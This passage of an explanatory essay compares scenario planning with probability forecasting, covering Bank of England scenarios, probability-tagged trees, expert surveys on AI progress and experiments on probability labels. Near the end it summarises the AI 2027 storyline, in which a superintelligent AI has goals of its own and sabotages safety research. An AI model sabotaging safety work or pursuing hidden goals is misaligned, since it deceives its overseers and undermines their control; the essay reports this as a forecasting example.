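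Shamik Dhar, the chief economist of BNY Mellon Investment Management, describes in the same collection how his firm does this. The firm gives each scenario a central path, a spread around that path and a probability. Dhar combines the spreads in proportion to the probabilities and draws the result as a fan chart, so a fund manager can see both the stories and the overall risk. He doesn't recommend this method to policymakers, whose problems are different. One is that the Bank's nine members disagreed in April about which scenario deserved the most weight. To use it, they would have had to negotiate a compromise or publish nine sets of numbers, and most readers would have looked at only one set.

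Since July, the Bank has published a separate forecast beside its set of scenarios. Taylor thinks a central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it, because its staff build each scenario by changing something in a central case. He argues that if the Bank doesn't state its view, markets and commentators may supply one for it.

The drawback is that the forecast will sometimes be badly wrong in public. In July the Bank's central projection for inflation a year ahead was 2.6%, lower than in any of the April scenarios, as Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026) noted. By November the expected peak was 5%, above even the 4.5% that The Straits Times had reported as July's warning. Both swings look bad for the Bank, but they show readers how quickly and how far its view can change. This is probably the best of the four remedies for an institution that already makes a forecast,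 but it would mean a good deal of extra work for a team of scenario planners that has never made one.

Goodhart's worry that readers will skip the scenarios remains partly unanswered. The Straits Times summary mentioned the worse outcome as well as the central one, which is mildly encouraging, but it is only one article.

### Whose fault it is

Goodhart blames the neglect of fan charts as much on the public and the media as on the charts themselves. He thinks people want a central forecast because they can base their plans on it and blame the Bank if anything goes wrong.

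Chris Giles, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, blames the Bank of England. In his response to Bernanke's review, in the same collection, he warned that disowning the central forecast and adding scenarios would make the Bank less transparent. He suspected that the Bank thought its reputation would be safer if outsiders had less information to judge it by. This is a serious charge against unweighted scenarios in general, because no one can show that an author's expectations were wrong if the author never stated them.

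Careful readers can avoid the mistake. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, explained in *Optimism in a time of coronavirus* that the Bank had published an illustrative scenario in May 2020 in place of its usual forecasts. The journalists who wrote "predicts" could have made the same distinction. Citrini Research is hardly to blame for a headline that contradicted the opening lines of its scenario, but it chose to write the scenario as a memo from the future, with unemployment to one decimal place, and must have known that this would make it more gripping.

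But authors can often foresee a misreading, and they can prevent some of it with far less effort than thousands of readers can. By April 2026 the Bank had seen what newspapers did with its 2020 scenario, and Goodhart had warned it about readers' attachment to the middle path. The Bank disclosed that Scenario C's energy prices were in the upper tail of what markets expected in the detailed chapter on the scenarios, about 70 pages in, but the summary at the front presented the three scenarios simply as "a range of possible outcomes". The committee could have moved the point about Scenario C to the summary without agreeing on any new probabilities.

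## Probability-tagged trees and other mixed methods

In April 2026, the Bank of England could have kept its three scenarios and still said roughly how likely each was. Several methods combine stories with probabilities. The most thorough is a probability-tagged tree, in which planners break the future into a series of questions and give every possible answer a probability. Each route through the tree is then a scenario with its own probability.

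### Building a tree

Suppose a minister wants to know how likely it is that AI will push up unemployment by 2030. Her team might proceed as follows:

1. Define the branch points. The team picks three questions. Will AI be able to do most office work as well and as cheaply as people by the end of 2028? If so, will most large firms use it for that work by the end of 2029? Will unemployment exceed 8% in December 2030? (A real team would have to define "most office work" much more tightly.)
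2. Make the answers at each branch point exclusive and exhaustive, so that they form a partition. "Yes" and "no" always do.
3. Ask experts for the probability of each answer, given the answers before it.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
5. Add up the results at the ends of the paths, which are called leaves, and check that they come to 1.

| AI can do most office work | Most large firms use it | Unemployment above 8% | Calculation | Probability |
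|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 3% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 27% |
| No | Not asked | Yes | 0.4 × 0.1 | 4% |
| No | Not asked | No | 0.4 × 0.9 | 36% |

The minister learns that the path she was worried about has a 12% chance, and that unemployment has a 19% chance of exceeding 8% by any path (12 + 3 + 4). Her team can still write a full story for any row, as long as readers understand that the probability covers every future that fits that row.

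The 12% is less solid than it looks. Few experts could defend 60% against 50% or 70%. If each of the three estimates on the path is 0.1 lower, the result halves, and if each is 0.1 higher, it nearly doubles:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But an expert who expects too much of AI will probably set the probability too high at every step.

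### When news arrives

The tree also gives the team a way to respond to early signs. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that large employers will halve their graduate recruitment by mid-2028 if the world is on the 12% path, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The sign is then three times as likely on the path as off it. If it appears, the path's new probability is:

(0.12 × 0.6) / (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.2) = 0.072 / 0.248 ≈ 29%

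Only the ratio matters here, so 90% and 30% would have given the same answer. If the sign has not appeared by mid-2028, the probability falls to about 6%.

The 20% is an average over the other five rows, and those rows differ. In the second row, where firms adopt AI but unemployment stays low, employers might also stop recruiting graduates. To update the whole table, the team would need to estimate how likely the sign is in each row.

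### What can go wrong

The leaves' probabilities can add up to 1 even when the team has left out a possible outcome. Suppose the answers to the question about firms had been "most large firms use AI" and "the government bans it", with a 50% chance each. The tree would have no branch for firms that prefer to keep their staff. An "anything else" branch would complete the list, but its probability would be hard to estimate, as with any catch-all.

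Leaving a question out of the tree does less damage than leaving out a possible answer to one. The tree has no branch point for a war, for example, but every row covers futures with and without one. The experts' 40% should already allow for the chance of war, although they may not have thought of it.

Giving a branch a probability of 0 is risky because it removes every path beyond that branch, and no later evidence can bring them back. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) cites Tetlock's finding that events political experts were 100% certain of happened only 80% of the time.

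When the steps depend on each other, experts can misjudge a path's probability if they forget to estimate each step given the answers before it. In the table, the overall chance that firms adopt capable AI is 30%, and the overall chance of high unemployment is 19%. Multiplying the overall figures for the three steps gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.19, or about 3%, for a path that has a 12% chance.

Battelle's cross-impact software instead handled dependence by using experts' estimates of how outcomes affected one another to move each outcome's probability up to 1 or down to 0. According to Millett, it then ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. With this method, experts don't have to imagine a whole history before each answer, but a table of pairwise effects can miss an effect that needs two conditions at once, such as capable AI and cheap electricity.

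Even correct conditional probabilities don't show what causes what. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win, which could be true simply because a bad economy helps them win. In the minister's tree, unemployment might be high after firms adopt AI partly because recessions raise unemployment and also push firms to cut costs by adopting AI. She could then block adoption and find that unemployment barely changed.

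As a remedy, Alexander suggests adding the other possible causes as questions. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths, which is far too many for a panel of people but fairly easy for an AI forecaster to handle. The Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. As of November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters.

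The way a team divides up a category can also change the category's total probability, because people tend to give higher totals when asked about the parts separately. An expert asked about high unemployment from any cause might say 19%. The same expert, asked separately about high unemployment caused mainly by AI, by a financial crisis, by an energy shock or by anything else, might say 12%, 6%, 5% and 4%, which add up to 27%. Each cause brings its own story to mind. The team can guard against this by asking for the total first and making the parts fit it, or by having two groups divide the category differently and comparing their totals.

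### Words and ranges

Planners who are uncomfortable with exact numbers can use verbal likelihood bands. An expert makes a rough judgement, and the planner publishes a word with a stated meaning, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. Readers get a ranking of the scenarios that doesn't look like a measurement.

Bands don't combine well, though. If each of three steps is "likely" given the ones before, the probability of the whole path could be anywhere from 17% (0.55³) to 51% (0.8³), so the path may well be unlikely. Bands also lose information, since scenarios at 56% and 79% get the same word while one at 54% gets a different one.

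Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding the forecasts to match common verbal categories made them less accurate. This is good evidence for using numbers on short-term questions like those in the tournament, but weaker evidence for using them in scenarios set in 2050, where the difference between 56% and 79% may be mostly noise.

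An expert using ranges gives a low and a high estimate for each step. If the three steps on the minister's path are 50–70%, 40–60% and 30–50%, the path's probability ranges from 6% to 21%. If a retraining programme had a break-even probability of 10%, the single estimate of 12% would favour it, but the range would not settle the choice because it extends below 10%.

Ranges widen quickly as a path gets longer, and after six or seven steps they may be too wide to be useful. The ranges at a branch point must also be consistent. An expert who gives "yes" 50–70% has to give "no" 30–50%, and the two can't both be at the top of their ranges. A reader who adds up the highest figures for every leaf will get a total above 100%.

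### Three speeds of AI progress

A team that doesn't need a whole tree can ask experts for the probabilities of a few broad scenario classes. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In its slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In its moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In its rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

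*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, from a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the 69 economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The general public gave them 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%, which leaves about 42% for the moderate one. The team asked anyone whose three probabilities didn't add up to 1 to revise them.

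These averages hide a lot of disagreement. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, in the institute's regular panel survey, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

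Respondents also forecast the economy under each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth of about 2.5% in the late 2040s overall, but 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. By asking separately about AI and the economy, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run was mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. A government that wanted better forecasts should therefore probably spend more on studying AI's economic effects than on predicting when very capable AI will arrive.

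Scenario probabilities also make it possible to check whether conditional forecasts are consistent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. (A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.) The overall figure was 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If these experts weighted the scenarios as the economists did, their figure for moderate progress, *m*, would have to satisfy:

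0.386 × 1% + 0.474 × m + 0.140 × 5% = 2%

This gives an *m* of about 1.9%, which is between the slow and rapid figures, as it should be. The check is rough because it mixes averages and medians from different groups.

Respondents judged which of the three scenarios a panel of experts would call the best match, so every possible future counts toward one of them. A world in which AI stopped improving in 2026 would count as slow progress. The 38.6% is therefore the probability of a future closer to the slow scenario than to the other two, including futures that don't fit its description. The best match would also be hard to choose if AI's abilities advanced unevenly. For example, experts might disagree if AI did years of research in days but robots still couldn't load a dishwasher.

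*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which could push people's answers upwards. A survey author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. How the options are split matters here too, because two of the three describe large advances. If the institute had divided slow progress into "stalled" and "slow", the two together might have received more than 38.6%.

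The post also drew attention to an error in how the institute had reported its first results. The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then published the average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, as probabilities. But a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025. The 23% and the later 14% therefore don't show that experts have become more sceptical about rapid progress.

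The newer figures may also be too low. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026. The panel has since raised some of its expectations. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Todd's review of the missed forecasts also gives reason to treat 14% as provisional.

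### Finding questions worth asking

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for choosing which questions to put in a tree. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then named earlier events that would change that probability considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For some events, that chance assumed that an earlier event in the interviewee's tree had happened.

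The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how much they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change people's minds.

The minister's tree shows why both parts matter. Graduate recruitment has about a 25% chance of halving, which would raise the probability of the worrying path from 12% to 29%. A more dramatic hypothetical sign might raise it to 80% but have only a 1% chance of appearing. By one simple measure, the expected fall in variance, the recruitment question would remove about 9% of the uncertainty about the path and the dramatic one about 4%.

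McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. One of the best questions is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The forecasting platform Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series in which the public can forecast four of the most informative questions and how each answer would affect the risk of extinction.

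Even the highest-scoring question would settle only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The forecasters spent no more than a minute on some of their answers. People may also change their minds less than they expect to, which nobody can check until the first questions resolve in 2030. Questions about whether developers had aligned AI were more informative to the experts, who were mostly worried about AI, than to the sceptical superforecasters. So a government that used this method would have to decide whose uncertainty it wanted to reduce.

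### Forecasts attached to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock would keep the planners' scenarios and attach a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each one. They think scenarios give too broad a view to act on, and single forecasts give too narrow a view. Because forecasters do little better than guesswork beyond three to five years, Scoblic and Tetlock would forecast the early signs of a distant scenario rather than estimate its probability directly.

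Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050 that RAND published in 2020: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. For "Triumphant China" they suggest asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. If the forecasts all rise, policymakers get a warning before any of the events happens. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* draws on the same idea.

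The weak point is the link between the signs and the scenario. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, not by more than 10%. Neither result is much evidence against a triumphant China in 2050, because taking the island and growing that fast were both unlikely even on the way to that future. If growth above 10% had a 5% chance on the triumphant path and a 1% chance off it, its absence would barely lower the scenario's probability. A cluster needs some signs that are very likely to appear if the scenario is unfolding, so that their absence is real evidence against it.

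Signs can also share a cause, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a diverse set of questions. Suppose a path starts with a probability of 12%, and three signs appear that are each three times as likely on that path as on the others. If the signs are independent evidence, the path's probability rises to about 79%. If all three follow from the same economic boom, they may amount to one sign, and the probability should be closer to 29%.

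The dates and figures in a storyline can serve as early signs too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the *AI 2027* storyline and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to roughly 75%. At 65%, the storyline's advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. These results are useful evidence about speed, but not about which of the storyline's two endings is likelier, because events before the endings diverge fit both equally well.

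### Does the most likely future come back?

Planners have an old objection that managers will plan only for the most likely future, and it applies to tagged trees too. The minister's officials may see 36% beside the future in which AI falls short and unemployment stays low, and ignore the other futures. The planners have some reason to worry, since Scoblic and Tetlock write that decision makers "need to know which future is most likely".

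Forecasters can reply that the tag is itself a warning, because a scenario with a 36% chance has a 64% chance of not happening. An official who prefers an untagged scenario may treat it as nearly certain without noticing. Millett adds that teams can revise probabilities as news arrives, which should make them less likely to keep favouring one scenario out of habit.

The top row also depends on how the team drew the tree. If they had left out the question about firms, the two rows in which AI is capable but unemployment stays low would have merged into one with a 45% chance (18 + 27). Officials would then have had a different "most likely future", even though nobody had changed their mind. Officials therefore have good reason not to plan around the top row, but they might do so anyway. The team could make this less tempting by sorting the table by how much each future would harm the country,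 which would probably put the 12% row first.

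## Experiments on scenarios and probability labels

Planners predict that managers who see "36%" beside one scenario will plan for that scenario alone, and that readers will trust the figure more than they should. Experiments can test both predictions, but the ones described here do so only indirectly. Some gave people a single possible event, such as a terrorist attack, with a probability attached, and others gave people several scenarios without probabilities. None put probabilities on a whole set of scenarios, which is the practice in dispute.

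### A number beside a story

For the dissertation Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, 305 people read a mock intelligence forecast of a terrorist attack. About half saw a likelihood of 5% and the rest 20%. The forecast gave this as a percentage, as a percentage with a range, as a frequency such as 5 in 100, or in words ("highly unlikely" for 5% and "fairly unlikely" for 20%). About half the readers also got a narrative describing the evidence. They then rated the risk on a scale that went up to 10:

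| Format | 5%, no narrative | 20%, no narrative | 5%, narrative | 20%, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frequency | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Percentage | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Percentage with range | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| All formats | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

On average, a 5% attack with a narrative seemed as risky as a 20% attack without one. The narrative narrowed the gap in perceived risk between the 5% and 20% attacks from about one point to 0.3. When the probabilities were given in words, the "highly unlikely" attack seemed riskier than the "fairly unlikely" one, but this reversal may be due to chance because each group had only about 20 people.

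These readers weren't necessarily wrong, because risk includes harm as well as likelihood, and someone who has read the evidence may reasonably disagree with an analyst's 5%. But across the dissertation's experiments, the narrative also affected people's judgements of likelihood more than the stated probability did.

In two studies reported in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) found that people who were good with numbers relied more on a forecast's stated likelihood, while people who were less good with them relied more on the narrative. When a forecast included a narrative, readers made better use of a percentage than of a frequency or a verbal label.

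One of the two studies, described in Peters's *Numeracy and risk perception*, had 58 participants, 91% of them graduate students. They read three forecasts of an attack that could kill or injure 1,000 people, with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even in this highly educated group, the less numerate participants' judgments of the attack's likelihood barely changed with the stated probability. Peters also cites an estimate that about half of Americans lack the basic maths needed to use the numbers in a newspaper.

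Stories seem to distract many readers from the probabilities, whereas planners worry that the probabilities will distract managers from the story. Printing a probability beside a vivid storyline may therefore be less harmful than planners fear, but also less useful than forecasters hope.

*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies with mock intelligence forecasts. A forecast's narrative seemed to affect people less when the forecast gave a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. People looking back on a forecast also tended to blame the forecasters less and find them more credible if they had given a range. Planners who won't publish "12%" because it looks too exact could therefore publish "6% to 21%" without much fear of seeming ignorant.

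### Officials who read numbers

American intelligence agencies have often preferred words to numbers, partly because they feared numbers would make a judgement look more rigorous than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, drew two predictions from this fear. If numbers create false confidence, officials who see them should be more willing to approve a risky action and less willing to wait for more information.

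They tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on 1,458 people recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and most also read about a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. One group saw the probabilities in words and the other in numbers. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" or 65% likely that the hostages were in a particular compound, and "very likely" or 80% likely that soldiers could get them out alive if they were there.

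When numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. Among the 199 officials who read only that version of the rescue, average support on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The online participants were also less supportive when they saw numbers. Numbers made little difference overall among the remaining 208 officials, who read all three proposals, although support for the same version of the rescue again fell, by about 0.9 points.

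Numbers may have had this effect because people can multiply them. The chance of a successful rescue was 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

The officials who saw words may also have had different probabilities in mind from those shown to the other group. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each phrase, and gave the other group a figure near the middle of each part, so an "unlikely" civilian casualty became a 35% chance. But an earlier review of how people use such phrases put "unlikely" at about 16%. The officials who saw numbers may therefore have been reading about a more dangerous mission. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that numbers make people careful, but good evidence that misunderstanding a verbal label can change a decision.

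The same review put "very likely" at 85% and "almost certain" at 86%, so a planner who used both to rank two scenarios might convey no difference. Publishing definitions only partly solves this problem. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), who tested four ways of presenting such phrases on 924 people, note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore guidelines on what the phrases mean.

### Officials who write numbers

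Friedman and colleagues found more support for the sceptics when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. They asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 people online 35 foreign policy questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered with percentages and half chose from the seven phrases.

The officials who used percentages had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who used phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. An official who feels fairly sure may write "95%" when asked for a number, but choose "very likely" over "almost certain" when asked for a phrase.

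The gap shrank from 14% to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by people's usual understanding of them. The gap also came mostly from the worst performers. Among officials who scored better than the median, those who used numbers did not do significantly worse than those who used phrases.

This seems to conflict with the tournament study in which rounding forecasts to verbal categories made them less accurate. But those forecasters had practice, while the officials were answering a one-off survey. Other research from the tournament found that an hour's training considerably reduced overconfidence. A scenario team that wants numbers from its experts should probably train them first.

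False precision therefore seems to be more of a problem for people who write probabilities than for those who read them, though the planners' argument is mostly about readers.

### Confidence after reading several scenarios

Planners hope that a set of scenarios will make people less sure of any one future. Paul Schoemaker tested this in experiments published in 1993. Business students chose a strategic issue, gave ranges for quantities that mattered to it, such as a company's market share, and widened those ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker proposed that scenarios offset people's usual overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, which makes an extreme outcome seem more believable when it is part of a detailed story.

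If that is right, scenarios work partly by making people misjudge probabilities. A planner might accept this if it gets managers to take extreme outcomes seriously. But the misjudgments do more harm when anyone uses the same scenarios to decide how much to spend preparing for each future.

Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. They asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group that read none. Schoemaker's experiment had no control group, so Kuhn and Sniezek's is probably the better evidence, though Schoemaker's business students knew more about their subject.

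Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts instead of students in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and others judged whether to invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. At one workshop, at an ocean port, 70% of the judgements changed after the experts considered several scenarios, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

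At a third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, from border crossings to highways. They chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. Planners want this kind of shift toward flexibility, and it occurred even though the scenarios carried no probabilities. However, none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues might have had the same effect.

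These results don't show that scenarios reliably reduce overconfidence. Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment with "surprising" values suggests that what planners ask for may matter more than whether they supply stories.

### Fixing on one scenario without a label

The workshops also provide some evidence on anchoring. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, and the experts spent the morning discussing it in groups. They then judged the investments again, before seeing the other scenarios. The question was still what the agency should do over the next 30 years, not what it should do if that scenario came true.

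Many experts changed their judgements of investments to fit their scenario. At the port, 63% of changes to judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's scenario were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall.

A randomly assigned scenario is no evidence about which future is coming, so the experts seem to have given theirs extra weight just because they had spent a morning on it. But each group decided for itself which investments were useful in its scenario, so the result could also be due to a persuasive member swaying both the group's verdict and the individual judgements.

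Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets, and asked for a forecast for the following week and a production order. Some students also got both a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product from the start. In one pair, the best case had customers liking a phone, and the worst case had a dispute threatening the supply of a key part.

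Students with scenarios missed the correct figure of 125 units by about 24 on average, compared with 17 for students without scenarios and 11 for ordinary statistical software. The production orders from students with scenarios would also have led to lower sales. These students still rated the scenarios as useful, at more than 4 out of 5.

The students seem to have picked whichever scenario matched the latest week and ignored the other. If sales had just gone up by chance, the best case seemed to explain why. For products with fairly steady sales, students raised their forecasts by about 1.5 units for each unit that the latest week's sales were above average when they had scenarios, compared with about 1.1 units when they didn't.

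The scenarios didn't make students allow for more uncertainty either. The true standard deviation of sales was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others, but the students' stated confidence implied roughly 5 or 6 for both kinds, whether or not they had read scenarios.

This experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage. The researchers had generated the sales figures at random around a fixed average, so nothing in the stories could affect the answer. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier might well matter. Most scenario planners are also trying to prepare for the next 20 years rather than forecast next week's sales. But the experiment shows that people given two opposite scenarios won't necessarily consider both.

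It also included an indirect test of verbal likelihoods within scenarios. Some students read mild versions, in which slightly higher demand was "possible", and others read strong ones, in which the company would "strongly expect" higher demand. The strength of the wording did not significantly affect the forecasts or the production decisions. Each student read two scenarios of the same strength, one for higher demand and one for lower, so the effects on the forecast could have cancelled out, but stronger wording should still have made students less certain, and it didn't.

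People may also prefer the scenario they would like to come true. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. This fits Millett's experience that executives favour scenarios that match their wishes.

Reading one scenario can change what people think another implies. In two experiments, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* compared people who saw only a best-case or worst-case scenario with people who also saw its opposite. Both groups forecast product demand and the level of a stock index, assuming the scenario came true. Seeing the opposite scenario changed the forecasts, although it describes a different future and should not have affected them. An organisation that asks how badly its plan would do in the worst case may therefore get a different answer depending on which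 other scenarios are in the set.

### Probabilities after scenarios

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that after scenario exercises, experts gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 1. Each scenario had made its own future seem more likely without making the others seem less likely. Ratings on Shackle's scale of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, but someone who used the experts' probabilities to divide up a budget would overspend.

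This result supports the planners' view that people find it hard to put probabilities on stories, but it also illustrates an advantage of asking for probabilities. If an expert gives four exclusive scenarios 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, anyone can see that the numbers add up to 140% and ask which are too high. Nobody could see this exaggeration if the expert only called all four scenarios plausible.

Experts may also be slow to change a probability once they have stated it. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports how much experts changed their beliefs when events surprised them. Those who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, made about 59% of the change that their own earlier estimates required. Hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, made about 19%. If the evidence should have cut a scenario's probability from 40% to 20%, a typical fox would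 have stopped at about 28% and a typical hedgehog at about 36%. Whether teams will revise their probabilities as news arrives, as Millett hopes, therefore depends a good deal on who is in the team.

### How to test the planners' prediction

These experiments show that people can fix on one scenario when nobody has told them which is most likely. They don't show whether adding probabilities would strengthen or weaken this tendency. The officials who read about the hostage rescue had to approve or reject one proposal, so they weren't choosing among several scenarios.

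A direct test would give managers the same three scenarios and offer them a precaution that helps only in the third. Suppose the scenarios have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, and the precaution has a break-even probability of 10%, so it is worth buying. One group would see no probabilities, another all three, and the last only the words "most likely" beside the first scenario.

If the planners are right, managers who see all three probabilities will reject the precaution about as often as those who see only "most likely", and more often than those who see no probabilities. If Millett is right, the managers without probabilities will often reject it too, because they will have chosen their own favourite scenario.

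## How AI scenarios state their likelihood

Few AI scenarios carry a probability, but their authors usually give readers some idea of how to interpret them. They do this in four main ways.

A modal scenario builds on the most likely value of a quantity, such as the most likely year for a breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined superhuman AI arriving in the year they considered most likely. A median scenario uses the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. *AI 2027* started out as a median scenario, before its lead author's views changed. A recommended scenario shows what its authors want to happen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". An unweighted set offers several futures without likelihoods, such as the five futures for 2030 that the UK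 Government Office for Science published in June 2026.

### Mode and median

Suppose an expert gives these chances for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later years | 43% in all | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, as long as no later year has more than a 20% chance. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50% during that year. There is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027.

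If a journalist asks this expert for one year, the better answer depends on which mistakes matter. 2027 is twice as likely as 2030 to be exactly right, but 2030 will usually be closer. Changing the answer from 2027 to 2030 makes it three years worse if the milestone arrives in 2027 and one year worse if it arrives in 2028. It makes the answer one year better for 2029, and three years better for 2030 or anything later. The average change in the error is:

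0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.12 × 1 − 0.53 × 3 = −0.96

So the median is about a year closer to the truth on average.

The mode also depends on how the expert divides up time. If nearly all of the last 43% falls in the 2030s, the most likely decade is the 2030s, even though the most likely year is 2027. An early mode also doesn't necessarily mean that the event is likely to happen soon. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year until it occurs, the most likely year is always the next one, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until the fourteenth year.

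### Why the story takes place in 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. By early 2027 OpenBrain's AI has nearly automated coding, and China steals the AI. Within about a year the AI has improved itself into a superintelligence, much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that it has goals of its own and is sabotaging safety research.

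Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained the choice of date in August 2026 on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. He said he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the project's lead author. They used a date close to Kokotajlo's median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, gives Lifland's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at that time as 2038. The group uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

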